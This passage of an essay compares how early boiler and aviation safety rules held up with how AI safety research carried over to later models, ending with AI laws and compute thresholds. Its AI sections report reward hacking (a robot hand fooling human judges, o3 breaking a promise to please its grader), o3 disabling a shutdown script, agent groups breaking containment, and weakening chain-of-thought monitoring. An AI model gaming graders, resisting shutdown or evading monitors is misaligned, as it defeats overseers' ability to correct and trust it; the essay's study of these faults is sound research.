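This calculation does not depend on the wing's material, so a spruce wing and an aluminium wing for the same aircraft must hold the same load of sand without breaking. Like the hydrostatic test for boilers, the sand test is a performance rule, and it suited both wood and metal wings, on biplanes and monoplanes.

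The required number can still go out of date. At 100 metres per second the same curve gives a load factor of more than 11, so regulators had to reconsider how much strength to require as aircraft became faster. The test also loads the wing only once, while it is new and standing still, so it can't show whether damp will weaken the glue, whether the wing will vibrate apart at high speed, or whether it will crack after thousands of smaller loads.

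### A law the industry asked for

American aviation companies wanted safety rules while aircraft design was still unsettled. According to the FAA, President Calvin Coolidge signed the Air Commerce Act on 20 May 1926 at the urging of industry leaders, who believed aircraft could not reach their full commercial potential without federal action. A 1925 law had given private airlines hope of a steady income by allowing the Post Office to hire them to carry mail. Many aviation leaders also thought federal regulation would give the public confidence in flying, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. Opponents of federal regulation either distrusted government interference or preferred to leave regulation to the states.

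Airlines had to persuade customers to board their aircraft, which gave them a commercial reason to care about safety that British factory owners had lacked. The factory owners' customers bought cloth and never had to stand near a boiler, and the owners had lobbied against boiler inspection for half a century.

The first regulator also came from the industry. William MacCracken, who helped draft the Act, had been general counsel of a mail airline he helped found. In August 1926 he became the first head of the Aeronautics Branch, the Commerce Department office that ran the new system.

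The *Air Commerce Act* (1926) required the U.S. Secretary of Commerce to rate aircraft for airworthiness. If an owner applied for registration more than eight months after the Act passed, the Secretary could require details of the aircraft's design and materials before registering it. Congress had written the dimensions of a reference boiler into the steamboat law of 1852, but it left the engineering requirements for aircraft to officials, who could change them without a new law.

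The first regulations took effect on 31 December 1926, after many conferences with pilots, manufacturers, airlines, the armed forces and the Post Office. The Branch amended them within three months, adding another class of pilot licence and an identification letter for experimental aircraft. It also checked changes to aircraft already in use. Until 1930, anyone who repaired a licensed aircraft had to send in detailed drawings and sometimes a stress analysis, a calculation of the forces in each part.

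The Branch certified very different machines under this system:

| Aircraft | Kind | Certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Buhl Airster | Open biplane with three seats | March 1927 |
| Detroit Gull | Glider | June 1930 |
| Pitcairn PCA-2 | Autogiro, held up by a freely turning rotor | April 1931 |
| Boeing 247 | All-metal monoplane with two engines | March 1933 |
| Douglas DC-3 | All-metal monoplane with two engines | May 1936 |

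By 15 January 1930 it had issued 287 type certificates, each covering one design, so the rules had not forced makers to use a single layout. The Boeing 247 received its certificate 36 days after its first flight and entered service two weeks later. The DC-3 received its certificate five months after its first flight. These dates suggest that any delay the early rules caused to the modern airliner was short. But as with the French boiler rules, any designs they discouraged would have left little trace.

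### Licences and the requirements that had to wait

Some pilots had licences long before the design of airliners settled. An American military board licensed civilian pilots in 1918 and 1919, though the government described this as a wartime security measure. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale was issuing certificates by the early 1920s, and the US Aeronautics Branch issued its first pilot's licence in April 1927.

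Registration was another early rule that did not depend on an aircraft's design. The letter N, which American jets still carry, identified American aircraft under an international convention of 1919. From March 1927, the Branch required it on American aircraft engaged in foreign commerce.

Licensing lasted because officials kept changing what a pilot had to know. In September 1929 the Army pilot James Doolittle became the first person to take off, fly a set course and land using only instruments. From January 1933 the Branch required pilots on scheduled interstate passenger services to show that they could fly specified manoeuvres by instruments alone. Officials could reasonably require pilots to pass a test in 1926, but they could not have included instrument flying in it.

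Equipment also limited what the Department could ask of airlines. Rules that took effect in October 1934 required airliners flying at night, or over ground with few places for an emergency landing, to have more than one engine and to be able to keep flying if one stopped. The twin-engined Boeing 247 and Douglas DC-2 were in service by then. The Department could legally have imposed the same requirements in 1927, but they would have grounded any airline whose aircraft could not meet them.

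### What the accident figures leave out

It is hard to tell whether the 1926 Act made flying safer, because the federal government began regular accident counts only under the Act, and there is no matching count for 1925. An early set covers the first half of 1928, when 390 civil aviation accidents killed 153 people. Scheduled flights accounted for only 34 of the accidents and six of the deaths. The figures don't include the distance flown, so they don't give an accident rate.

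The causes officials assigned suggest that structural failure accounted for a fairly small share of the accidents. They attributed 43 percent to pilots, 17 percent to engines, 10 percent to the weather and 9 percent to airports or terrain. That leaves about 21 percent for everything else, including structural failure. Pilot licences, weather reports and radio beacons may therefore have saved more people than strength requirements did, but a single set of figures is not enough to confirm this.

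Johnson (2000) reports in *The "Rock"* that the airlines had markedly fewer accidents in 1930 than in 1929. By then they also had more lighted routes and better radio, so it is unclear how much of the improvement was due to the certificates.

### The duty to publish

One of the Act's process rules needed no theory of aircraft. Congress told the Department of Commerce "to investigate, record, and make public the causes of accidents". MacCracken at first released detailed reports, but after pilots, manufacturers and airlines protested, he replaced them with summary statistics published twice a year.

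The Department defended this secrecy for years, arguing that witnesses would speak more frankly in private and that lawyers would use published findings to sue. Senator Hiram Bingham, one of the Act's architects, described a crash that inspectors could not explain until a friend of the dead pilot told them, in confidence, that the two had been drinking. Bingham thought the friend would have kept quiet if he had expected the public to hear of it.

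The argument has some force, but the secrecy was selective. In 1930 the Secretary of Commerce admitted to senators that his Department had told an airline the causes of a crash while withholding them from the victims' families. That January an airline's employees had destroyed a wreck near Kansas City during the night, with permission from a federal inspection supervisor. "We are trying to sell aviation to the public," he explained. Congress had made the same officials responsible for both promoting and regulating aviation.

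A duty to report accidents can come early and still have little effect. American aviation had one from 1926, but in February 1930 the Attorney General ruled that summary statistics were enough to satisfy it.

### The crash that killed Knute Rockne

On 31 March 1931, a Fokker F-10A airliner lost a wing over Bazaar, Kansas, and crashed, killing all eight people aboard, including Knute Rockne, the most famous football coach in the country. Newspapers demanded an explanation, and the Department broke its policy of silence within days.

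The Department's first explanation was wrong. On 3 April it announced that ice had probably broken a propeller and that the resulting vibration had torn off the wing. Investigators had not found the propeller when they dug out the engine, but they then found it deeper in the ground. On 8 April the Department said instead that ice had disabled the pilot's instruments in cloud, that the aircraft had gone into a steep dive, and that the pilot had pulled out too sharply for the wing to bear.

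On 4 May the Department withdrew 35 Fokkers from passenger service, which attracted more public attention than anything the Aeronautics Branch had done before, according to Aviation Week (1931). Clarence Young, MacCracken's successor, insisted that the withdrawal did not reflect on the aircraft's "basic design or original construction", as Time reported. The FAA's chronology, however, records that the investigation had found defective wing construction.

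Historians still disagree about the cause. Moisture may have leaked into the F-10A's laminated wood wing and weakened the glue. Aviation Safety Network mentions this but also points to flutter, a rapid vibration of the ailerons (the hinged surfaces that make an aircraft roll). Officials ordered aileron counterweights for every F-10A, which suggests they suspected flutter too. Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives' *Fokker F10* also favours flutter, brought on by excessive speed.

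The Branch acted against two possible causes of the crash without establishing which was responsible. Owners had to fit the counterweights and pay for periodic inspections. A strength test on a new wing would not necessarily have revealed either danger. Weak glue inside a wing was hard to see from outside, like the hidden crack in the Grover boiler.

A mechanic may have noticed the trouble before the crash. According to Notre Dame Magazine's *Mob Bombs Rockne Plane*, E. C. Long found the wing panels loose and refused to sign off the aircraft, but a supervisor signed instead. The magazine quotes Long telling this to federal investigators, but Aviation Safety Network reports that a mechanic came forward only 55 years after the crash. If the magazine's account is right, the airline had information about the loose wing, but no rule stopped a supervisor from overruling the mechanic who had inspected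 it.

By late June, 20 of the grounded Fokkers were flying again. But the inspections were expensive and passengers no longer trusted the type, so airlines eventually turned to the all-metal Boeing 247 and DC-2, according to the history magazine Origins. The inspection rule therefore helped settle the design.

Congress fixed the reporting rule in June 1934. Investigators could now summon witnesses and hold public hearings, and the Department had to publish a probable cause whenever an accident killed or seriously injured someone. Courts could not use the reports as evidence in lawsuits, which resolved the Department's main objection. Bingham had proposed most of these changes in 1929, and, as with the steamboat law of 1838, a disaster gave people a reason to adopt them.

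### How an aeroplane should handle

Strength requirements came early because an engineer could express them as a number and check them by loading the aircraft with sand. But a strong aircraft can still be exhausting or dangerous to fly if it responds too slowly, or so sharply that a small hand movement throws it off course.

Designers knew from the beginning that handling mattered. The Wright brothers succeeded partly because their machine handled well enough for short flights, and they altered its handling as the flights grew longer (Harper and Cooper, 1984, *Handling Qualities and Pilot Evaluation*). But a pilot's opinion that an aircraft felt heavy or nervous could not be turned into a rule until someone found out which measurable properties produced it.

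Edward Warner, an aeronautical engineer, made the first American attempt at a set of requirements in 1937, while advising Douglas on the DC-4, a large four-engine airliner. Warner also sat on the main committee of the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA), the government's research body, and asked it to test an aircraft against his list. The resulting study, *Preliminary Investigation of the Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (Soulé, 1940), showed that several requirements needed revision.

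Robert Gilruth then led a larger programme at NACA. In his report, *Requirements for Satisfactory Flying Qualities of Airplanes* (1943), he explains why the work had taken so long. Engineers had wanted numerical criteria for several years, but preliminary studies showed that they did not have enough data. They first had to measure the in-flight behaviour of many aircraft and then compare the measurements with pilots' opinions of the aircraft.

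The researchers expected pilots' opinions to depend mainly on how far they had to move the controls and how hard they had to push or pull, in normal flight and in manoeuvres. An engineer can measure both the movement and the force. Suppose pilots like one aircraft that needs a pull of 20 pounds to raise the load factor from 1 to 2, and complain about another that needs 80. With enough such comparisons, the engineer can set a limit between the forces pilots like and those they complain about. Nobody can tell from a single aircraft which of its many properties the pilots dislike.

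People who favour waiting can reasonably cite this case. The airliner's layout had settled by about 1936, and usable handling requirements followed within a decade. But engineers still had to collect the missing knowledge from many different aircraft, and a wide variety of designs may even have helped them. Nobody knows whether a similar programme in the 1920s would have produced criteria that still suited the faster aircraft of the 1940s.

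Warner's draft also shows that an early standard can be useful even when parts of it are wrong. It gave the researchers something definite to test, and because it was a private specification for one aircraft, the rest of the industry did not have to follow its mistakes.

### What the Comet's tests missed

The British de Havilland Comet began the world's first passenger jet service on 2 May 1952. It flew so high that it needed a pressurised cabin. On each flight, the cabin pressure stretched the fuselage's metal slightly, and the metal relaxed when the pressure fell.

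Metal that easily survives a single load may crack after thousands of smaller ones, a process engineers call fatigue. Designers of the metal airliners of the 1930s concentrated on static strength and gave fatigue little or no thought, according to Wanhill, Molent and Barter (2015). By the time of the Comet, regulators knew that fatigue mattered, but their fatigue requirements were still the same for aircraft with and without pressurised cabins.

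The cabin's normal working pressure was about 8.25 pounds per square inch above that of the air outside. FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* explains that the rules required a test at 1.33 times this figure, or about 11 pounds. De Havilland chose to test at twice the working pressure, or 16.5 pounds. It pressurised one prototype fuselage about 30 times to between one and two times the working pressure, and then another 2,000 times to slightly more than the working pressure.

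Regulators began to ask for more fatigue testing of pressurised cabins in the summer of 1953, when Comets were already carrying passengers. De Havilland had already tested a prototype, and now put it through further cycles at normal pressure. It lasted for 16,000 before cracking at the corner of a squarish window. The result looked reassuring because the company expected each aircraft to make only 10,000 flights.

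On 10 January 1954 a Comet broke up near Elba and killed 35 people. Engineers modified the other Comets "to cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". Those possibilities included fatigue of the wing but not of the fuselage. The Comets returned to service on 23 March, and on 8 April another broke up near Naples, killing 21.

Investigators then put a complete Comet fuselage in a tank and pumped water in and out of the cabin to simulate flights. They used water because it compresses far less than air, so a crack would not turn into an explosion. The fuselage failed at the corner of a window, and investigators later recovered a piece of the Elba aircraft that showed clear signs of fatigue.

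| Fuselage | Pressure cycles before it failed |
|---|---|
| Prototype, overloaded before the fatigue test | 16,000 |
| Comet in the water tank | 3,060, including 1,230 real flights |
| Comet lost near Elba | 1,290 |
| Comet lost near Naples | 900 |

The extra-severe pressure test had made the fatigue test's results misleading. It overloaded the metal at the test fuselage's window corners, where the stress was much higher than de Havilland had calculated, and permanently changed the metal in a way that made it more resistant to fatigue. The aircraft that carried passengers had never been through this pressure test. French officials had found in 1828 that an excessive pressure test could have the opposite effect on a boiler, weakening it rather than strengthening it.

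Testing a new fuselage would have revealed the danger, but not its full extent. The fuselage tested in the tank lasted more than three times as long as the Comet that crashed near Naples, so an engineer who tested only one new fuselage would still have needed a wide safety margin to allow for variation between Comets.

British rules revised in 1948 already required the chance of a disastrous fatigue failure to be "extremely remote". The Comet did not meet this standard, but nobody knew until the crashes. As with boilers, it was easier to forbid the failure than to test for it. In July 1956 regulators made the test more specific by requiring makers to repeatedly load a complete pressure cabin that had not already been used in strength tests.

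LeCun's comparison with turbojet safety in 1920 fits this part of the history fairly well. Frank Whittle did not patent his jet engine until 1930, and nobody in 1920 could have written the 1956 rule. But the Comet's fatal weakness was in its cabin, not its engines, and the aircraft depended on early rules as well as late ones. Its pilots had licences, its makers had to prove its strength under load, and public inquiries examined its crashes.

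De Havilland had predicted how long critical parts would last and given each a safe life, after which it was due for repair or replacement. Boeing and other manufacturers of the time relied less on such predictions. Boeing designed the 707 so that other parts could take over the load if one failed, and so that the structure would stop or turn a crack. This often added weight or complexity, but it gave passengers some protection when the engineers' estimate was wrong. Later standards combined the two approaches by requiring a damaged aircraft to remain safe until the next inspection was due to find the damage. Even so, in April 1988 an 18-foot section of fuselage tore off an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 in flight, after inspectors had missed fatigue damage and failed bonding in its skin.

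## Which AI safety research carried over to later models

The sand test suited both wooden and metal wings, while fatigue tests of whole cabins became urgent only when airliners were pressurised. AI safety research is now old enough to sort in a similar way. In 2016 and 2017, many researchers worked with game-playing programs, simulated robots and image classifiers. By 2026, they were mostly worried about language models that write software, act on their own and work in groups. An early project can still be useful after such a change if its problem persists, its method still works or its findings are still true, though few projects meet all three conditions.

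### How settled is AI's design?

The layout of the network has changed fairly little since Google researchers published the transformer in June 2017, and most leading language models still use it. A transformer splits text into short pieces called tokens and passes them through many layers. In each layer, a step called attention lets every token draw on information from earlier ones, and then a block of simple units called neurons processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model gives a probability for every possible next token.

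Developers have mostly improved this layout in small steps, as they do once a design has settled. Many models are now "mixtures of experts", in which a router sends each token to only a few of the blocks of neurons. In October 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot published Kimi Linear, which replaces three of every four attention layers with a kind that needs less computation. Outsiders can't follow all these changes because the leading American companies keep their designs secret.

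The way developers train and use these networks has changed much more. In 2020 a language model learned mainly by predicting text from the internet. From 2022 developers also trained models on people's preferences. From late 2024 they relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader, often automated, scores the attempts. Models trained this way often write out long reasoning before they answer. By 2026 companies were running large groups of agents together. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that some of these groups broke containment that summer, often without the companies' knowledge.

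LeCun expects a bigger break from current language models, with a system that would predict an abstract summary of what happens next instead of the next word. Meta released a video model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, in June 2025, while he was still its chief AI scientist. The model learned from more than a million hours of video. After further training on about 62 hours of robot recordings, it could plan simple movements for a robot arm. Google showed a different alternative, Gemini Diffusion, in May 2025. It drafts a whole passage and refines it in several steps, whereas an ordinary language model writes one token after another.

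V-JEPA 2 is built from transformer layers, so the transformer layout might survive even if LeCun is right about language models. But the network would learn to predict something different, and that would do more damage to safety methods that rely on text than to methods that examine the layers.

An official writing a safety standard in 2026 could therefore treat the network's layout as roughly settled, much as a steamboat inspector in 1845 could treat the engine. But the official could not assume that developers would still train or use the networks the same way three years later.

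### Learning from human feedback

People can easily tell a good backflip from a bad one, but they would struggle to write a formula that scores it, and the same is true of many other tasks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) showed that a machine could learn such a score from people's choices. It was published in June 2017, the same month as the transformer paper.

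As *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the procedure, people watched two clips of the machine's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. It gave each clip a total score, *R*, and turned the scores into a probability:

probability that a person prefers clip A = e^*R*(A) / (e^*R*(A) + e^*R*(B))

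If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the person prefers A. If people choose A more often than that, training widens the gap between the scores. The machine then learns to get high scores from the reward model. To save people's time, the researchers trained several reward models and asked people about the clips those models disagreed on most.

The method worked on Atari games and simulated robots without giving the machine access to the real score. People judged less than 1 percent of its interactions with the game or simulator, and about an hour of their time was enough to teach it some new behaviours.

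The formula applies to any two pieces of behaviour that a person can compare, so it works for answers to a question as well as for games and robots. In 2022 OpenAI used the method on its language model GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). A safety method that researchers had tested on simple simulated bodies thus became a standard part of making chatbots, with little change to the mathematics.

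Systems trained on human judgments can learn to satisfy the judges without doing the task, and this fault also carried over to later models. In 2017 OpenAI described a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object. It learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the human judges as if it were grasping it.

Nine years later, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research looked for a similar fault in o3, an OpenAI reasoning model (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026). The fault is hard to detect. A model that pursues its grader's approval and one that pursues its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers had to separate the two aims artificially.

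Researchers trained two copies of a version of o3 on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents described the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores its grader, its beliefs about what the grader rewards should make little difference to whether it breaks the promise.

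| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's behavior depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. As training went on, models also increasingly favored what the grader wanted over what users and developers wanted on coding tasks. In a separate experiment, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

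These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the percentages don't describe the product OpenAI sold. The documents also made honesty more prominent, which probably lowered the rate of broken promises in both earlier copies. The grader in this training was a program, whereas in 2017 it was a person choosing between clips. The 2017 observation therefore looks more general, since the fault appears with either kind of judge. American truck engines of the 1990s had a version of the same fault by design, because their makers had programmed them to recognise the emissions test.

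### Mathematics for any agent

MIRI tried to make its research independent of design by studying what would be true of any machine that pursues a goal. For example, in the 2015 paper *Corrigibility*, Nate Soares and colleagues asked how to build an agent that lets people switch it off.

As in Russell's coffee example, an agent that expects 10 points for working and none for being switched off gains by disabling its off switch. If its makers offer it 20 points for being off, it gains by pressing the switch itself or tricking someone into pressing it. If they balance the rewards exactly, so that it expects 10 points either way, it has no reason to interfere with the switch, but also no reason to keep the switch working or to put one on any machine it builds. Soares and colleagues examined several proposals and found none that met all their requirements.

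The problem has since come up in language models. In 2025 the research group Palisade reported that o3 sometimes disabled a shutdown script to finish a set of mathematics problems, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that models stopped doing this when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority. The models may have been confused about which instruction took priority, which is a different fault from the one MIRI analysed. This makes it less clear that MIRI's explanation carried over along with the problem.

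MIRI's solutions have carried over much less. Its 2016 paper *Logical Induction* describes a method for a reasoner with limited time to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. The paper proves that the method has many attractive properties, but it is far too slow for practical use, and no leading developer seems to train its models with it.

In late 2020 MIRI said that a set of projects it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, though these were separate from its older mathematical work. By 2024 it thought the whole field was very unlikely to solve alignment in time, and it turned to persuading governments to stop the development of more powerful AI. Its mathematics team left that year to continue independently.

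This verdict partly reflects timing, so it doesn't prove that the mathematics was irrelevant. If Ord is right that some research must proceed through a long sequence of steps, a theory started in 2014 might need more time than AI developers have left it. Still, the results are disappointing for anyone who hoped to avoid the risk of studying the wrong machine by studying all agents at once. They apply to almost any design, but ten years later nobody has used them to make a leading model safer in any obvious way.

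### Looking inside networks

Interpretability researchers carried the idea of superposition from image networks to language models, and it may have led them to pursue the wrong approach for several years. The idea came partly from a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers thought that a network with too few neurons for its concepts packs unrelated concepts together wherever they don't interfere. If networks work this way, studying neurons one at a time is nearly hopeless, and researchers first have to train a second network to separate the concepts.

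Early results on language models seemed to confirm the idea. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that the neuron is not a natural unit for people to understand. The median neuron in the small one-layer model it studied scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. An OpenAI project the same year could explain only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

Nick Cammarata, who had started the OpenAI project and helped study InceptionV1, changed his mind in October 2026. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers had misread the early examples. *Media Monitor* reports his explanation that the famous neuron responded to a V shape found in both cats and cars.

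Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements that help deep networks learn, without changing its size or training data. In the last layer, researchers had been able to interpret almost no neurons in the original, but he could easily interpret 99 to 100 percent in the new version. He concluded that researchers had mistaken flaws in one architecture, made worse by weak tools, for a law about neural networks.

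Cammarata then studied Qwen3-32B, an open language model. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and he counted each sign as a separate half. He estimated that about 90 percent of these halves had one main job and another 7 percent had two related ones, which left 2 to 4 percent that nobody yet understood. He calls these audits preliminary and says the numbers depend on what counts as one job.

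Other researchers have tested parts of this claim:

- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of another Qwen model. Its prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. Using short written descriptions of neurons, a second model could tell with 95 percent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a given passage, compared with random text.
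- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, part of an Anthropic research programme, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron promotes the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel, which looks like two jobs until someone notices that the output is the same.
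- A group that writes as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, pointed out that all of Tigges and colleagues' figures on how few neurons matter came from one model. It tested 23.

The last of these tests matters most for later designs. Inneratom-ai measured the share of its neurons each model needed per token to keep its error from rising by more than 2.9 percent. In the Gemma 3 family, that share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families of dense (not mixture-of-experts) models, though in one by only 40 percent.

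A person reading one neuron description per second would need about 79 hours to read 286,000 of them, which would explain only a single token. AI agents could do the reading, but somebody would still have to work out how the neurons combine. Critics of Cammarata make a similar point. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford thinks the essay is little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the workings of the best models.

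The results are mixed for practical safety work. In a second article, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons usually detected harmful text less well than a classifier trained on labelled examples. The neurons were about as good as trained tools at steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find faults that researchers had deliberately hidden in a model.

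People who would wait for a settled design can fairly cite this history. If Cammarata is right, researchers drew a general conclusion from a flawed early network and spent years building tools to work around a problem that better engineering was already removing. People who would start early can answer that the basic method, watching what makes a neuron fire and what it affects, works on both kinds of network. They can also point out that Cammarata found the mistake by returning to the old network, which was small enough to retrain many times.

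Neither side can count on the next design being as easy to interpret. The engineers who made InceptionV1's successors easier to interpret were trying to make them learn better, and another improvement could make models harder to interpret. The LessWrong writer testingthewaters (2026) complains in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether the new techniques work on their unpublished architectures. The writer expects at least some of the techniques to transfer, perhaps until networks that feed their own output back into themselves become the norm.

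Two of the largest interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team has made much the same change. It now favours work likely to help immediately or within 6 to 18 months, partly because it needs to investigate misbehaviour that models have already shown.

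### Reading a model's reasoning

The Atari programs of 2017 produced no text, so researchers could not have used them to study written reasoning. Such study became possible when developers trained language models to work through problems in text before answering. An overseer, usually another AI model, can read that text and stop an agent that is planning something harmful. In July 2025 Tomek Korbak and colleagues called this a fragile opportunity, because models with later designs might reason in a form that nobody can read.

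Monitoring of models' written reasoning has weakened faster than the transformer has changed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any working. According to the Chinese news site ifeng (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems estimated to take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the earlier models in the test had managed only problems estimated to take about 6 minutes. AISI still considers monitoring useful, but overseers have less to read when a model can solve harder problems without written working.

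In research at OpenAI, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without writing out their steps when basic training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Developers have been trying to improve prediction all along, so a developer could keep the same architecture, improve the model in the ordinary way, and gradually lose chain-of-thought monitoring as a safety method.

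Lindsey reports the same trend at Anthropic, whose Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without showing its reasoning. This is another reason his team changed its plan and now wants monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Research that began with image networks may therefore have to replace research that began with chatbots.

AISI's *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), published in May, drew on 25 interviews with experts and predicted that the foundations of oversight would erode unless somebody intervened. By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found many of the relevant properties weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The forecast gave developers about half a year's notice, which is useful only if they have a replacement for the method.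 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) stresses that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee how their agents will behave.

Reading a model's reasoning was still worth doing because it took little effort and exposed some of o3's tendency to try to please its graders. On tests designed to bring this out, Højmark and colleagues found explicit discussion of graders in about 30 percent of o3's transcripts. But a standard that required developers to monitor their models only this way would depend on readable reasoning, a feature that is already fading.

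### From one situation to another

Even within one model, safety training may not carry over to situations unlike those in the training. Kutasov and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), using older Claude models. When they trained a model directly on cases resembling a test of fictional dilemmas, its score on that test improved, but its behaviour in separate audits did not. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas worked better, reducing its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though advising someone on a dilemma is quite different from facing one itself. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped.

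These results suggest that a model learns more from reasons than from examples of the right answer. They come from a few kinds of test, though, and Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The results and Lindsey's account can both be true if some kinds of training generalise and developers can't yet predict which ones will.

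Some evidence suggests that safety methods can carry over to a different model. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods that reduce ten known faults, including deception and flattery. The agents developed their methods on small models, and the best ones still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers who had up to eight hours each. Public tests already measure these faults, so the agents could check every attempt, which would not be possible for a fault that no test yet detects.

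### Do weak models tell us about strong ones?

Someone who favours waiting could accept all these results and still doubt they matter, because the systems people fear most would be far more capable than any tested. Some researchers who want to start early share this doubt. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Hubinger, 2025) that he considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remains very worried about future ones.

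Højmark and colleagues' experiment shows why a model's good behaviour today is limited evidence of how it will behave later. A model that follows its grader may behave well only until the grader is missing or easy to fool, or until the model no longer needs the grader's approval. A very capable model might reach that point in situations no tester can safely reproduce.

Researchers have two partial answers. One is to deliberately build the feared fault into a weak model and see whether their tools find it. Shone and Dunlap did this with hidden behaviours, and Højmark and colleagues checked their method on models with known goals before relying on it. The Franklin Institute's experiments with small boilers were much like this, but water boils the same way in small and large boilers. AI researchers have no comparable reason to think that a planted fault resembles one that a strong model would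 develop on its own.

Researchers can also measure how a property changes as models improve. The o3 versions became more sensitive to their grader during training, newer models solve harder problems without visible reasoning, and larger ones use more neurons for each token. All three trends make oversight harder, and researchers found them by studying models that were not yet dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. That counts against the claim that researchers can learn nothing from present systems. It doesn't show that current fixes will work on later models. A fix that works on a model 4.7 times larger has been tested across only a small part of the range of model sizes, since the largest Gemma 3 model alone is about 100 times the size of the smallest.

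A trend also can't reveal an ability that appears suddenly or a fault that nobody thought to measure. Early AI research has so far been better at finding lasting problems than lasting solutions. Learning from human feedback is the main exception among these four lines of work, though its best-known fault also carried over to later models.

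## AI laws and standards written while the technology changes

Legislators have had to write AI laws while researchers are still learning which safeguards carry over from one model to the next. The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024 and California's SB 53 in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026.

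None of these laws prescribes how many layers a network should have or how developers should train it. The EU Act comes closest to a construction rule by requiring systems for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring or credit scoring, to log events automatically. It also sets a performance rule for these systems, which must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but it gives no number. The Act bans some practices outright, including the use of manipulative systems that are likely to cause significant harm.

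Most of the other duties are procedural, such as managing risks, keeping records, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

A law also has to define which developers it covers, and that definition depends more on the technology's design. In California and New York, the duties apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than a set number of computing operations. This compute threshold doesn't tell anyone what to do, so it isn't a construction, performance or process rule. But if a dangerous model falls below it, the duties don't apply to that model, however well legislators have written them.

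### Counting operations

Under the EU Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that this count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

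For an ordinary transformer, engineers estimate the operations in the original run with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens takes about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, just under California's threshold and almost ten times Europe's. With 25,000 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, the training would take about 111 days.

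Training compute appealed to legislators because larger training runs had generally produced more capable models. Developers can also estimate compute before training starts, and a compute threshold doesn't require anyone to agree first on a test for dangerous abilities. It also exempts most small companies and universities, because they can't afford such large runs.

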